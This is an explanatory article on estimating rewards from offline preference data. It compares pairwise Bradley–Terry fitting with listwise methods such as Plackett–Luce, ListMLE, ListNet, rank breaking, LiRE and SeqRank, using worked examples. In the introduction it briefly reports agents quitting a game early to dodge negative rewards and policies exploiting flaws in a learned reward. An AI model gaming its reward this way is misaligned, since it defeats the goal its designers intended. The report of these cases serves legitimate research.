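# Listwise reward estimation from offline preference data, compared with pairwise Bradley–Terry estimation

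## What does reward estimation from pairwise comparisons do?

Offline preference-based reinforcement learning trains a controller, such as the software that moves a robot arm, from recordings of past behaviour and people's judgements about which stretches of that behaviour are better. One algorithm estimates a formula for success from the judgements, so nobody writes one by hand. A second algorithm then uses the same recordings to find a way of acting that scores well on that formula. Annotators usually judge two recordings at a time, and researchers usually turn their judgements into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical tool for ranking things from paired contests. Listwise reward estimation is a newer alternative that works from orderings of several recordings.

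### States, actions, rewards and recordings

A simulated robot arm has to press a button from above. At every moment the arm and the button are in some *state*, roughly the positions of everything that matters. The controller picks an *action*, a small motor command, which changes the state. A *reward* is a number that measures how good the step was, and a *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lays out the standard formal setting, in which the aim is to find a policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards often counting for a little less.

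Somebody has to supply the reward, which is hard to do well. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated walking robot whose hand-built reward combines terms for survival and forward movement with a penalty for control effort. A small mistake in such a formula can produce strange behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues mention agents that left a game early to avoid negative rewards. Judging behaviour is often much easier than writing the formula. Few people could specify a good backflip in terms of joint angles, but most can tell which of two attempts looks better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot to do backflips from about an hour of such comparisons.

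Their system worked *online*. People compared short clips of the policy's recent behavior, the system updated the reward estimate from their choices, and the policy continued learning from the new estimate. If the policy exploited a flaw in the estimated reward, the exploit could appear in later clips, and people could judge it worse. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons online improved performance and kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses of the learned reward.

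The offline setting removes that loop. The learner receives a fixed dataset of recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed, often from an unknown policy. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* that letting an untrained policy explore can be expensive or dangerous in fields such as robotics and logistics, where old data may already exist. But nobody can run a new policy to see what it does or ask annotators about behaviour that the recordings don't contain, so a mistake in the estimated reward remains uncorrected. Much therefore depends on coverage (how well the data represent the desired behaviour) and on pessimism (assigning low values where data are sparse).

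### From recordings to a policy

The usual pipeline first cuts the recordings into *segments*, short stretches of consecutive states and actions. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) uses segments of 25 steps, while Christiano and colleagues used clips of one or two seconds. The pipeline draws two segments at random, shows them to an annotator, and draws two new ones for the next question.

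The annotator gives one of three *answers*: the first segment is better, the second is better, or they are equal. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average question. They could also declare two segments incomparable, in which case the researchers discarded the question. In benchmark experiments, a program often answers instead of a person, because the experimenters know the true reward and hide it from the learner. Choi and colleagues' program adds up the true rewards in each segment and answers "equal" if the sums differ by less than 12.5. True rewards in their button-pressing task run from 0 to 10 per step, so a segment can earn at most 250.

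The next step is to train a *reward network*, a neural network that takes the state and action of a single step and returns a number. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this step-by-step design as the most common, but they argue for networks that take a whole stretch of behaviour as input, since a burst of speed may look good in isolation and still end in a fall. Training adjusts the network until its numbers agree with the annotators' answers. The trained network then labels every step in the dataset, including those no annotator saw. Choi and colleagues average the rewards from three such networks and rescale the result so that the lowest reward in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1.

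The recordings now include rewards, so an offline reinforcement learning algorithm can train a policy on them. Most work in this area uses Kostrikov and colleagues' *implicit Q-learning* (IQL). IQL estimates how much future reward the better recorded actions in each state lead to, without evaluating actions missing from the data. It then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that did better than the estimate for their state.

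This approach is still in use. Yuan and colleagues relabel the dataset with a learned reward and run IQL on it. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a replacement, but describes reward learning followed by offline training as typical of existing methods.

### The Bradley–Terry model

How does an answer such as "the first one is better" become a training signal for a network that grades single steps? The link is a model of the annotator. Call the two segments A and B. Write r for the network's reward for one step, and R(A) for the *segment reward*, the sum of r over all the steps in A. The model gives the probability that the annotator prefers A:

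P(A ≻ B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The first form gives each segment a positive strength, exp(R), and makes its probability of winning equal to its share of the total strength. The exponential is the model's *score function*, which turns a segment's reward into a strength, and other choices are possible. Dividing through by exp(R(A)) gives the second form, which shows that the probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, though the model is older than Elo's system. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (Han, Luo and Xu, 2026) traces it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and then to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952.

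*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one derivation of this curve. The derivation assumes that every item has a true value, that each annotator perceives that value plus a personal error, and that the annotator picks whichever item seems better. If the difference between the two errors follows a standard logistic distribution, the result is exactly the formula above. A normal distribution would give a slightly different curve, so the logistic form is partly a matter of convenience.

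A more serious assumption is that people judge a segment only by the sum of the rewards collected inside it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, dispute this with an example of two cars. One is speeding towards a brick wall and hasn't hit it yet. The other escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The first segment has the higher sum, since the crash lies outside it, but most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose judging a segment by how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones, which predicted human preferences better than the sum did in their grid-world experiment. The objection is a good one, but it applies to both pairwise and ranking methods, since both normally use the sum.

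Fitting the model means *maximum likelihood*: choosing the network weights that give the collected answers the highest probability. In practice one minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, which is the *cross-entropy loss*. For one pair it is

loss = −y · log P(A ≻ B) − (1 − y) · log P(B ≻ A)

where y is 1 if the annotator preferred A, 0 if the annotator preferred B, and 0.5 for a tie. The total loss adds this up over all pairs.

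A tie is labeled 0.5, which counts in the loss as half a win for each segment. The loss for such a pair is lowest when R(A) equals R(B), so the label draws the two rewards together, as one would want. But this loss isn't strictly the likelihood of the annotator's answer, because, as Knox and colleagues note, the model assumes one segment always wins and gives a tie zero probability.

### What one answer does to the rewards

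Suppose the network currently gives R(A) = 1 and R(B) = 2, and the annotator says A is better. The model gives that answer a probability of 1 / (1 + e), or about 0.27, so the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31.

The derivative of the loss with respect to R(A) is P(A ≻ B) − y, here 0.27 − 1 = −0.73. The derivative with respect to R(B) is its negative, +0.73. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it raises R(A) and lowers R(B) by the same amount. With a step size of 0.5, the new values are R(A) = 1.37 and R(B) = 1.63, and the probability of the annotator's answer rises to 0.43. A second step gives R(A) = 1.65 and R(B) = 1.35, which matches the annotator's preference for A. The updates shrink as the predicted probability of the annotator's answer rises, and once R(A) exceeds R(B) by 3, the size of each derivative is only 0.05.

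If the annotator had called the segments equal, the first gradient would have been 0.27 − 0.5 = −0.23. This has the same direction but is less than a third as large, and it shrinks to zero as the two estimated rewards become equal.

R(A) and R(B) are each a sum of 25 outputs of one network, although this arithmetic treats them as two free numbers. The loss contains only the sums, so it pushes all 25 step rewards in A upwards equally, whether or not a particular step affected the annotator's choice. Only other comparisons, in which similar steps appear alongside worse ones, can show which steps deserved the credit. Because every step shares the same weights, a change made for A and B also shifts the rewards of segments outside this comparison.

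If segment A beats segment B in their only comparison, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their estimated rewards grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Han and colleagues cite Lester Ford's 1957 proof that a unique, finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists if and only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other item. Separate pairs that are each compared once can never meet this condition if each segment's reward is fitted independently. In practice, the gap stays finite because training stops after a set number of passes through the data. Many reward networks also end in a function that keeps each step's reward between −1 and 1, which confines the reward of a 25-step segment to between −25 and 25.

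### What the answers leave open

In the worked example, the two rewards added up to 3 throughout because the loss depends only on the difference between them. Adding the same constant to all segment rewards leaves every difference unchanged, and therefore every probability and the loss. The answers can therefore determine segment rewards only up to an added constant, however many we collect. Christiano and colleagues set this constant by shifting their rewards to an average of zero, and Choi and colleagues set it by rescaling theirs to between 0 and 1. Both choices are conventions.

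Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider an ambiguity harmless if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same policy. The missing constant passes this test if every episode lasts equally long, since it changes the return of every policy by the same amount. It can fail if episodes vary in length. Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is to get there fast. Adding 2 to every step's reward gives the robot +1 per step, so it earns more by taking longer. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes two remedies, which are to give all episodes the same length or to let a finished episode continue forever in a final state with zero reward.

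This problem is worse when the pairs share no items. Suppose one annotator compares A with B and another compares C with D. Adding 10 to both C and D changes neither comparison, so we can't tell from these two answers whether C is better than A. *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025) notes that the model generally needs one extra condition for each connected group, meaning a group of items linked by chains of comparisons. Five hundred answers about separate pairs involve 1,000 segments in 500 unconnected groups, which leaves 500 constants undetermined.

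In its classical use, the Bradley–Terry model has many comparisons for each item. Sun and colleagues give the example of a public contest between chatbots, in which 130 language models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model. Reward estimation for language models typically has only half as many comparisons as items, far below the theoretical minimum (of order N log N for N items) for estimating a separate score for each one. It still works because a network computes each score from features of the item, much as a sports analyst might rate a new team from its line-up before it has played a match. Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions and with enough pairs, such a network can recover the reward up to a single constant.

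This reasoning was developed for language models, but it also applies to robot segments. If C contains steps that resemble steps in A, the shared network gives them similar rewards, and this places C relative to A. The accuracy of that placement depends on how closely the steps resemble each other and how well the network generalises from the resemblance. With only a few hundred answers and a complicated task, the placement may well be unreliable.

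The alternative is to make the link in the data. In pairwise estimation, an annotator with time for 500 answers can judge 500 separate pairs and see each of 1,000 segments once. In listwise estimation, the same annotator compares fewer segments, each with several others, until they form a ranking that shows how they stand relative to each other. Choi and colleagues do this in their method, LiRE, with the same three possible answers and the same number of answers. Collecting rankings does not dictate the loss. One can split a ranking back into pairs and apply the loss given above, or fit it whole with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to orderings.

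## How does a ranking of several segments become a reward estimate?

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. To rank three segments, an annotator chooses the best of the three, then the better of the remaining two. Each segment has the same strength as in the Bradley–Terry model, exp(R), and its probability of being chosen is its share of the total strength of the segments not yet ranked. Longer rankings work the same way, with choices continuing until one segment remains.

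For three segments, the probability of the order A, B, C is therefore

P(A ≻ B ≻ C) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)) + exp(R(C))) × exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(B)) + exp(R(C)))

A last factor, for choosing C from a set that holds only C, is always 1. For a ranking of K, write π(1) for the best segment, π(2) for the next, and so on. The probability is then a product over the positions j = 1 to K:

P(π) = ∏ exp(R(π(j))) / (exp(R(π(j))) + exp(R(π(j+1))) + … + exp(R(π(K))))

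If K is 2, only the first factor matters, and it is the Bradley–Terry formula. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses the same model for people's rankings of a language model's replies.

Suppose the rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Their strengths are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. A comes first with probability 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665, and B then beats C with probability 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.731. The probability of the full ranking A, B, C is the product, 0.486, so an annotator who fits the model perfectly gives the correct order slightly less than half the time.

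### Luce's choice axiom

The second choice is assumed to depend on the same strengths as the first. This assumption comes from the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce introduced in 1959. Under this axiom, the odds of choosing one item over another don't depend on which other items are available. In the example, the odds of choosing A over B are 0.665 to 0.245 when C is present and 0.731 to 0.269 when it is absent, which is about 2.72 to 1 in both cases.

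The axiom implies that the probability of choosing an item is its strength divided by the total strength of the available items. Extending this from single choices to whole rankings requires one more condition. Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, state that each position in the ranking comes from a separate choice among the remaining items. The model is also named after the statistician Robin Plackett, who published *The Analysis of Permutations* in 1975.

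The axiom looks doubtful when two segments are nearly identical. Suppose A and B are equally good, so an annotator picks each half the time. A third segment, C, comes from the same recording as A but starts one step later. All three have the same reward, so the model gives each a one-in-three chance of coming first. But an annotator who prefers B to A will almost certainly prefer B to C too, so B should still come first about half the time. Offline datasets can easily contain such overlapping segments. Separate pairwise questions avoid this particular problem because each involves only two segments.

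### One error per segment

The same formula can also be derived from what economists call a random utility model, in which the annotator perceives each segment's value R with some error ε and sorts the segments by perceived value, R + ε. This model yields exactly the Plackett–Luce probabilities if the errors are independent and follow the standard *Gumbel distribution*, a lopsided bell curve under which the chance of an error below x is exp(−exp(−x)).

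The reason is easiest to see as a race. Define a finishing time for each segment, T = exp(−(R + ε)), so that a higher perceived value means an earlier finish. With Gumbel errors, T follows an exponential distribution with rate exp(R), the same kind of waiting time as for the decay of a radioactive atom. In the example the average times are 0.14 for A, 0.37 for B and 1 for C. Two standard facts about exponential waiting times do the rest:

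- The chance that a given runner finishes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. This is the first factor in the formula.
- Exponential waiting times have no memory. Once A has finished, the time that B and C still need has the same distribution as it had at the start. They in effect begin a new race at their old rates, which gives the second factor.

In the race, C's time doesn't affect whether A finishes before B, so A ranks above B with probability exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))), however many other segments take part. This *pairwise marginal* is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. Han and Xu give the general property, called internal consistency, that the relative order of any subset follows the Plackett–Luce model with the same rewards. The Bradley–Terry model also follows from the same errors, because the difference between two independent Gumbel errors has a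 logistic distribution, which Sun and colleagues assumed when deriving the model.

### Three pairs are not one ranking

The probability of a ranking generally differs from the product of its pairwise probabilities, even if every pair obeys Bradley–Terry. Suppose A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0. Then A beats B with probability 0.731, B beats C with probability 0.731, and A beats C with probability 0.881. The product is 0.471, but the probability of the ranking A > B > C under the Plackett–Luce model is 0.486. The table shows where the difference comes from.

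| Outcome | One Plackett–Luce ranking | Three independent Bradley–Terry answers |
|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B ≻ C | 0.486 | 0.471 |
| B ≻ A ≻ C | 0.216 | 0.173 |
| A ≻ C ≻ B | 0.179 | 0.173 |
| C ≻ A ≻ B | 0.066 | 0.023 |
| B ≻ C ≻ A | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| C ≻ B ≻ A | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| A cycle | 0 | 0.127 |

Three separate pairwise answers can form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Independent Bradley–Terry answers do so with probability 0.127 here, but a ranking cannot contain a cycle. An annotator who ranks three segments makes one error about each segment and then sorts them, while an annotator who answers three independent questions makes new errors each time, so the answers can conflict.

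Under Bradley–Terry, the two possible cycles, one in each direction, are always equally likely. This equality is Luce's product rule. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that classical derivations of Luce's model use the product rule when the data consist of pairs, and the choice axiom when choices from every possible set are available.

The two models still differ after the cycles are discarded. Rescaling the remaining probabilities in the right-hand column to add up to 1 raises the probability of the correct order to 0.540, well above the 0.486 under Plackett–Luce. With independent pairs, swapping A and B is exactly as likely as swapping B and C, since the reward gap is 1 in both cases. Under Plackett–Luce, swapping A and B is more likely (0.216 against 0.179) because the best segment is chosen first. If the annotator instead picked the worst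 segment first, with strengths exp(−R), these two figures would be reversed. The model assumes that people rank from the top down, but whether they do is an empirical question.

### The whole ranking at once: ListMLE

Estimating rewards requires a loss that falls as the network's segment rewards better match the observed ranking. Much of the work on such losses was done for search engines, where the items are documents and the aim is to put the most relevant ones on top. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007), in *Learning to Rank*, argued that pairwise training ignores the fact that the task is to predict a list, and proposed using whole lists as training examples.

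The most direct listwise loss is the negative logarithm of the Plackett–Luce probability. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*, introduced it to the field under the name *ListMLE*, for maximum likelihood estimation on lists. Written out, it is a sum over the positions j:

loss = Σ [ log(exp(R(π(j))) + … + exp(R(π(K)))) − R(π(j)) ]

For the order A, B, C and rewards 2, 1 and 0, the loss is −log 0.486, or 0.721. A program can compute the loss in time proportional to K by keeping a running total of the strengths from the bottom of the list upwards. The loss is convex in the segment rewards, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. With a deep reward network, this guarantee applies only to the network's outputs, not to its weights.

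### Matching top-one probabilities: ListNet

Cao and colleagues' own method, *ListNet*, came a year earlier and works differently. Documents in search datasets often have numerical grades, such as 0, 1 or 2 for relevance. ListNet uses the Plackett–Luce formula to turn these grades into a probability for every possible order of the documents. It does the same with the network's scores, then trains the network to bring the probabilities from its scores close to those from the grades.

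The trouble is the number of orders. Ten items have 10 factorial, or 3,628,800, and Xia and colleagues put the cost of the full loss for n items at the order of n! · n, against n for ListMLE. So ListNet in practice compares only the probabilities that each item comes first. With s for the target scores, the loss is

loss = −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ, where qᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sₖ) and pᵢ = exp(R(i)) / Σ exp(R(k))

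This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for a classifier with n categories, but with graded targets. The loss can also match the probabilities of the first two or three places, but the number of terms grows quickly. Ten items give 90 terms for the first two places and 720 for the first three. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastic Top-k ListNet*, reduced the computation by training on a random sample of these partial orders.

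ListNet needs target scores to estimate rewards, but a ranking doesn't contain any. When Choi and colleagues tested a ListNet-style loss as an alternative in LiRE, they assigned scores by rank, spaced evenly up to the highest reward that the network can give. With three ranks and a maximum of 3, the targets would be 3, 2 and 1, and the top-one probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The loss is then lowest when the estimated rewards lie exactly 1 apart. The annotator never said that the gaps were equal, so the equal spacing comes from how the targets were set.

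Xia and colleagues criticised ListNet because its loss can penalise a correct ranking. Once the estimated gap between two correctly ordered items exceeds the target gap, the loss rises again. In their synthetic test, the share of lists that ListNet ordered correctly varied from 0.77 to 0.92 depending on the rule for turning ranks into scores. ListMLE needs no such rule, and its loss on a single ranking keeps falling as the gaps widen in the right direction.

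Luo and colleagues also object that the highest score can dominate training. If ten segments have target scores 1 apart, the best has a top-one probability of 0.632, while the worst two have about 0.0001 and 0.0002. In principle, the loss still reaches its minimum only when all the gaps between scores are right, but a difference of 0.0001 gives the network almost no training signal for ordering the last two.

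### Rank breaking

The remaining option is to turn the ranking back into pairs. *Rank breaking* lists every pair of segments in the ranking, labels the higher one as the winner, and adds up the Bradley–Terry losses as if an annotator had judged each pair independently:

loss = Σ log(1 + exp(−(R(π(j)) − R(π(t))))), over all positions j < t

A ranking of K segments contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so three segments give 3 pairs and ten give 45. In the example, the losses for the three pairs add up to 0.313 + 0.313 + 0.127 = 0.753. The best-known use of this method is in language models. Zhu and colleagues describe how OpenAI split rankings into pairs to train the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

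The method is justified because each pair on its own follows Bradley–Terry if the ranking follows Plackett–Luce. But it also treats the pairs as independent, which they are not. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, yet the loss still adds 0.127 for that pair. Han and Xu therefore call the sum a *quasi-likelihood*. Given enough rankings, it still yields the right rewards, though somewhat less precisely than the full likelihood.

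The split needs to cover all the pairs, not just neighbours in the ranking, even if keeping only neighbours would save effort or avoid the redundant pair. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, A and B are neighbours in four of the six possible orders. When they are neighbours, A ranks ahead with probability 0.697, but the correct figure is 0.731. A Bradley–Terry fit to neighbours alone would therefore place A and B too close together, no matter how much data one collected.

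### How the losses move the rewards

ListMLE and rank breaking treat the same order as right, but they correct a wrong estimate differently. The derivative of each loss with respect to one segment's reward is easy to interpret, and as before, gradient descent moves the reward in the direction opposite to the derivative's sign.

For ListMLE, the derivative of the loss with respect to a segment's reward is the sum of the model's probabilities that the segment would win each choice in which it was still available, minus 1 for the choice it did win. For rank breaking, Han and Xu show that the derivative is the segment's actual rank minus its expected rank under the model. If a segment came third and its expected rank was 2, the derivative is +1 and training lowers its reward.

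At rewards 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, with the observed order A, B, C, the derivatives of the ListMLE loss with respect to the rewards are −0.335, −0.024 and +0.359. Those of the rank-breaking loss are −0.388, 0 and +0.388. Reducing either loss raises A's reward and lowers C's by similar amounts. Rank breaking leaves B's reward unchanged because B is as likely to lose to A as it is to beat C, so its expected rank is exactly 2, the same as its observed rank.

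The contrast is clearer at the start of training, when the network might give all three segments the same reward. The next table shows the derivatives in that case for the same observed order. It also includes ListNet, whose targets are the top-one probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

| Segment | ListMLE | Rank breaking | ListNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ranked first) | −0.67 | −1.00 | −0.33 |
| B (ranked second) | −0.17 | 0.00 | +0.09 |
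| C (ranked third) | +0.83 | +1.00 | +0.24 |

ListMLE raises B a little, rank breaking leaves it unchanged, and ListNet lowers it because B's target probability of coming first is below one third. Rank breaking raises the best segment by as much as it lowers the worst. ListMLE lowers the worst segment by more than it raises the best, and the difference grows with the length of the list. With ten equally rated segments, the derivative of the ListMLE loss is −0.90 for the top segment and +1.93 for the bottom one, because the top segment is picked in the only choice that includes it, while the bottom segment is passed over nine times. ListMLE's first step raises six of the ten segments and lowers four, while rank breaking raises five and lowers five.

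Comparing the sizes of the derivatives takes some care because they depend on whether the loss is summed or averaged over pairs. With ten segments, each segment appears in nine pairs, so the derivatives of the summed rank-breaking loss run from −4.5 to +4.5. Choi and colleagues average the loss over pairs, which shrinks the derivatives to between −0.1 and +0.1. Such rescaling does not remove the difference in shape.

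### Ties, and the choice in reward learning

The Plackett–Luce model doesn't allow ties, but annotators who may answer "equal" will produce them. The three losses handle ties differently. For ListMLE, Xia and colleagues randomly picked one full order consistent with the data. Liu (2009), in *Learning to Rank for Information Retrieval*, describes an alternative that computes the loss for every consistent order and uses the smallest. ListNet can give tied segments the same target score. Rank breaking needs no change because the pairwise loss already accepts a label of 0.5. This is convenient for ranked lists, since whole groups of segments may be tied.

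Reward learning adopted both the likelihood and the splitting, and Yu and colleagues list them as the ways to learn a reward from rankings. The field had already used the Plackett–Luce model in a less obvious form. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a 2008 method that infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations, assumes that the expert produces a course of behaviour with probability proportional to exp(R). That amounts to the first choice in a Plackett–Luce ranking of everything the expert could have done, which is why Zhu and colleagues treat the two problems together.

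None of these losses requires the exponential. Liu writes the model with a general function in its place and mentions a linear one as a possibility. Choi and colleagues use a linear score function in LiRE, so a segment's strength equals its reward. A linear strength R is the same as an exponential strength with reward log R, so the race still works, but the Gumbel errors now apply to the logarithm of the reward.

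The name Listwise Reward Estimation (LiRE) is therefore a little misleading, because "listwise" describes the data, not the loss. In their main experiments, Choi and colleagues take all the pairs from each ranked list, including ties, and train on them with a pairwise loss. They also tried a ListNet-style loss, applied to ten segments from the list at each training step, but it did worse on most of their tasks.

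## How is a ranked list built from pairwise answers?

An annotator can rank K segments by looking at all of them together and putting them in order, or by comparing two at a time while a program chooses the pairs so that the answers determine an order. LiRE uses pairwise comparisons because Choi and colleagues consider richer kinds of feedback too laborious and expensive to collect.

### Asking for the whole order at once

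A single request to rank ten items yields 45 pairs, but the annotator has to do all the sorting. Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, keep K, the number of items ranked at once, far below the total number of items, on the grounds that people can't judge many options well at once. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that ranking robot behaviour means remembering several clips at the same time. Unlike search results, the clips don't stay on the screen, so an annotator may well have forgotten the first by the tenth.

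The evidence on how many items people can order reliably comes mostly from consumer surveys, and it is unclear. In *On the Use of Probit Based Models for Ranking Data Analysis*, Nair, Bhat and colleagues report that several earlier studies found the same pattern when fitting the Plackett–Luce model. Adding the lower ranks to people's top choices shrinks the estimated effects towards zero, as if the lower ranks contained more noise. The usual interpretation is that people rank their favourites carefully and the rest carelessly.

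Yan and Yoo offer a different explanation in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*. With Gumbel errors, each choice is independent of how the items above it were ordered. If the real errors have even a slightly different shape, this independence fails, and the fitted effects can shrink although the respondent ranked every item with equal care. Nair and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a model with normally distributed errors. The shrinkage therefore doesn't prove that people rank badly or establish a safe maximum for K.

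*What Makes Sentences Semantically Related* (2021) uses a compromise called best-worst scaling, in which annotators see four items and pick only the best and the worst. Those two picks determine the order of five of the six pairs, all except the middle two items. About 2N such questions are enough for reliable scores on N items.

### Letting a program do the sorting

The number of pairwise answers needed to build a ranking depends heavily on which pairs are compared. Two neighbours in a ranking have no item between them, so their order can't be inferred from other answers and an annotator has to compare them directly. Randomly chosen pairs are rarely neighbours. Maystre and Grossglauser (2015), in *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning*, note that recovering a ranking of n items from random pairs takes on the order of n² answers, even if every answer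 is correct. A sorting algorithm, which chooses each pair based on earlier answers, needs on the order of n log n.

In *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting*, Jang, Chang and colleagues (2022) had two technicians rank 50 brain scans by how badly the patient's movement had spoiled the image. Comparing every scan with every other took 1,225 answers, but when a sorting algorithm chose the pairs, the technicians needed only 206 and 211. Their rankings also agreed slightly better with sorting, with a correlation of 0.77 compared with 0.71 for the full set of comparisons.

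Sorting reduced the time spent by less than it reduced the number of answers. The more experienced technician spent 3.17 seconds on each sorting question and 1.23 seconds on each question in the full set, so the total time fell from 25 minutes to just under 11. Jang and colleagues suspect that the technicians hurried through the full set because they knew they had 1,225 questions to answer. Sorting questions may also be harder, since they increasingly involve items of similar quality.

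### LiRE's algorithm

Choi and colleagues build the list using binary insertion sort, with an extra rule for ties. The list consists of groups of equally good segments, ordered from worst to best.

1. The program draws a random segment, which becomes the first group.
2. It draws a new segment and asks the annotator to compare it with one member of the middle group.
3. If the answer is "equal", the new segment joins that group. If the new segment is better, the program repeats the question with the middle of the upper half, and if it is worse, with the middle of the lower half. When no groups remain to check, the segment forms a new group at that point.
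4. The program keeps adding segments until it has used Q answers, then starts a new list.
5. Once the total budget is spent, it takes all the pairs from each list. Segments in the same group count as ties, and otherwise the one in the higher group wins.

Suppose a list has seven groups, ordered from worst to best. The annotator first compares a new segment with one from group 4 and finds it better, so groups 1 to 3 need no comparison. The annotator then finds it worse than one from group 6 and better than one from group 5. After these three answers, the new segment becomes its own group between 5 and 6. Its order relative to the other four groups follows by *transitivity*, the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. An incorrect answer can place a segment on the wrong side of many others.

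Choi and colleagues assume that ties are transitive as well, but their simulated annotator doesn't always satisfy this. With its tie threshold of 12.5, a segment with a reward of 110 ties with segments at 100 and 120, but the segment at 120 is preferred to the one at 100. The group a segment joins can therefore depend on which member of the group it is compared with.

### Sixteen segments

Placing a new segment in a list of m groups takes at most log₂(m + 1) answers, rounded up. If there are no ties, the second segment needs 1 answer, the third and fourth need up to 2 each, the next four up to 3 each, and the last eight up to 4 each. Sorting 16 segments therefore takes at most 1 + 4 + 12 + 32 = 49 answers.

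No other way of choosing the questions could do much better. Sixteen segments can be ordered in about 20.9 trillion ways, and 44 two-way answers can distinguish only about 17.6 trillion of them, so any method sometimes needs at least 45 answers.

The finished list of 16 segments contains 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs. The annotator judged at most 49 of them, and the program inferred the rest. If the annotator had instead judged 49 separate pairs, the dataset would contain only those 49 pairs, covering 98 segments.

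Two ratios describe this trade-off. Hwang and colleagues define *feedback efficiency* as the number of pairs obtained per answer, and Choi and colleagues define *sample diversity* as the number of segments seen per answer. Separate pairs have a feedback efficiency of 1 and a sample diversity of 2. For the list of 16, the values are 2.45 and 0.33. A list of 64 contains 2,016 pairs and takes at most 321 answers, which gives 6.3 and 0.20. Longer lists yield more pairs per answer because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the length, while the number of answers grows slightly faster than the length.

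Feedback efficiency can flatter a method, however. The inferred pairs add nothing that the annotator's answers didn't already imply.

### SeqRank's two schemes

SeqRank, which Hwang and colleagues introduced a year before LiRE, needs only one answer for each new segment. The annotator compares the new segment with the previous one in the *sequential* scheme, or with the best segment so far in the *root* scheme.

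Hwang and colleagues illustrate both schemes with ten segments, whose true rewards in order of arrival are 2, 5, 1, 8, 6, 4, 3, 7, 9 and 10. Each scheme uses nine answers. In the sequential scheme, the annotator compares each segment with the next, starting with 2 and 5, then 5 and 1. Transitivity gives extra pairs only while the rewards keep rising or keep falling. The run 8, 6, 4, 3 gives six pairs from three answers, and so does the run 3, 7, 9, 10. The first three answers give only one pair each, for a total of 15. The answers don't determine how 2 compares with 8, because the direction changes between them.

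In the root scheme, segment 5 beats segment 2 and becomes the best so far. It then beats 1 and loses to 8. Segments 6, 4, 3 and 7 all lose to 8, then 8 loses to 9, and 9 loses to 10. The result is a tree with 10 at the top, in which each segment beats everything below it on its own branch. The tree gives the order of 26 pairs. The order among 5, 6, 4, 3 and 7 remains unknown because each was compared with 8 but not with the others. LiRE would need up to 25 answers for the same ten segments, but it would recover the order of all 45 pairs.

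Hwang and colleagues prove that, for segments in random order, feedback efficiency approaches 1.392 in the sequential scheme and 2 in the root scheme as the number of answers grows. Both schemes can do much better if the segments happen to arrive from worst to best, because either then gives a complete ranking. The table applies Hwang and colleagues' formulas to a budget of 49 answers without ties, and uses the maximum number of answers for LiRE.

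| Method | Segments | Pairs | Pairs per answer | Segments per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | 98 | 49 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| SeqRank, sequential | 50 | about 68 | 1.38 | 1.02 |
| SeqRank, root | 50 | about 91 | 1.86 | 1.02 |
| LiRE, one list | 16 | 120 | 2.45 | 0.33 |

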